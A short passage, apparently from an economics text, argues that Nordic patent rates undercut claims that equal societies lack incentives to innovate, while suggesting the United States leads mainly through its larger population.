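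These figures are strong evidence against the claim that equal countries lack the incentives to innovate, but they don't show that the Nordic countries could do without American technology. Because the United States has so many more people, its 49 patents per million came to about ten times as many patents as the three Nordic countries had together. Small countries may therefore borrow most of their technology from large ones whatever their tax systems. If so, the United States leads because of its size and could redistribute more without slowing innovation worldwide.
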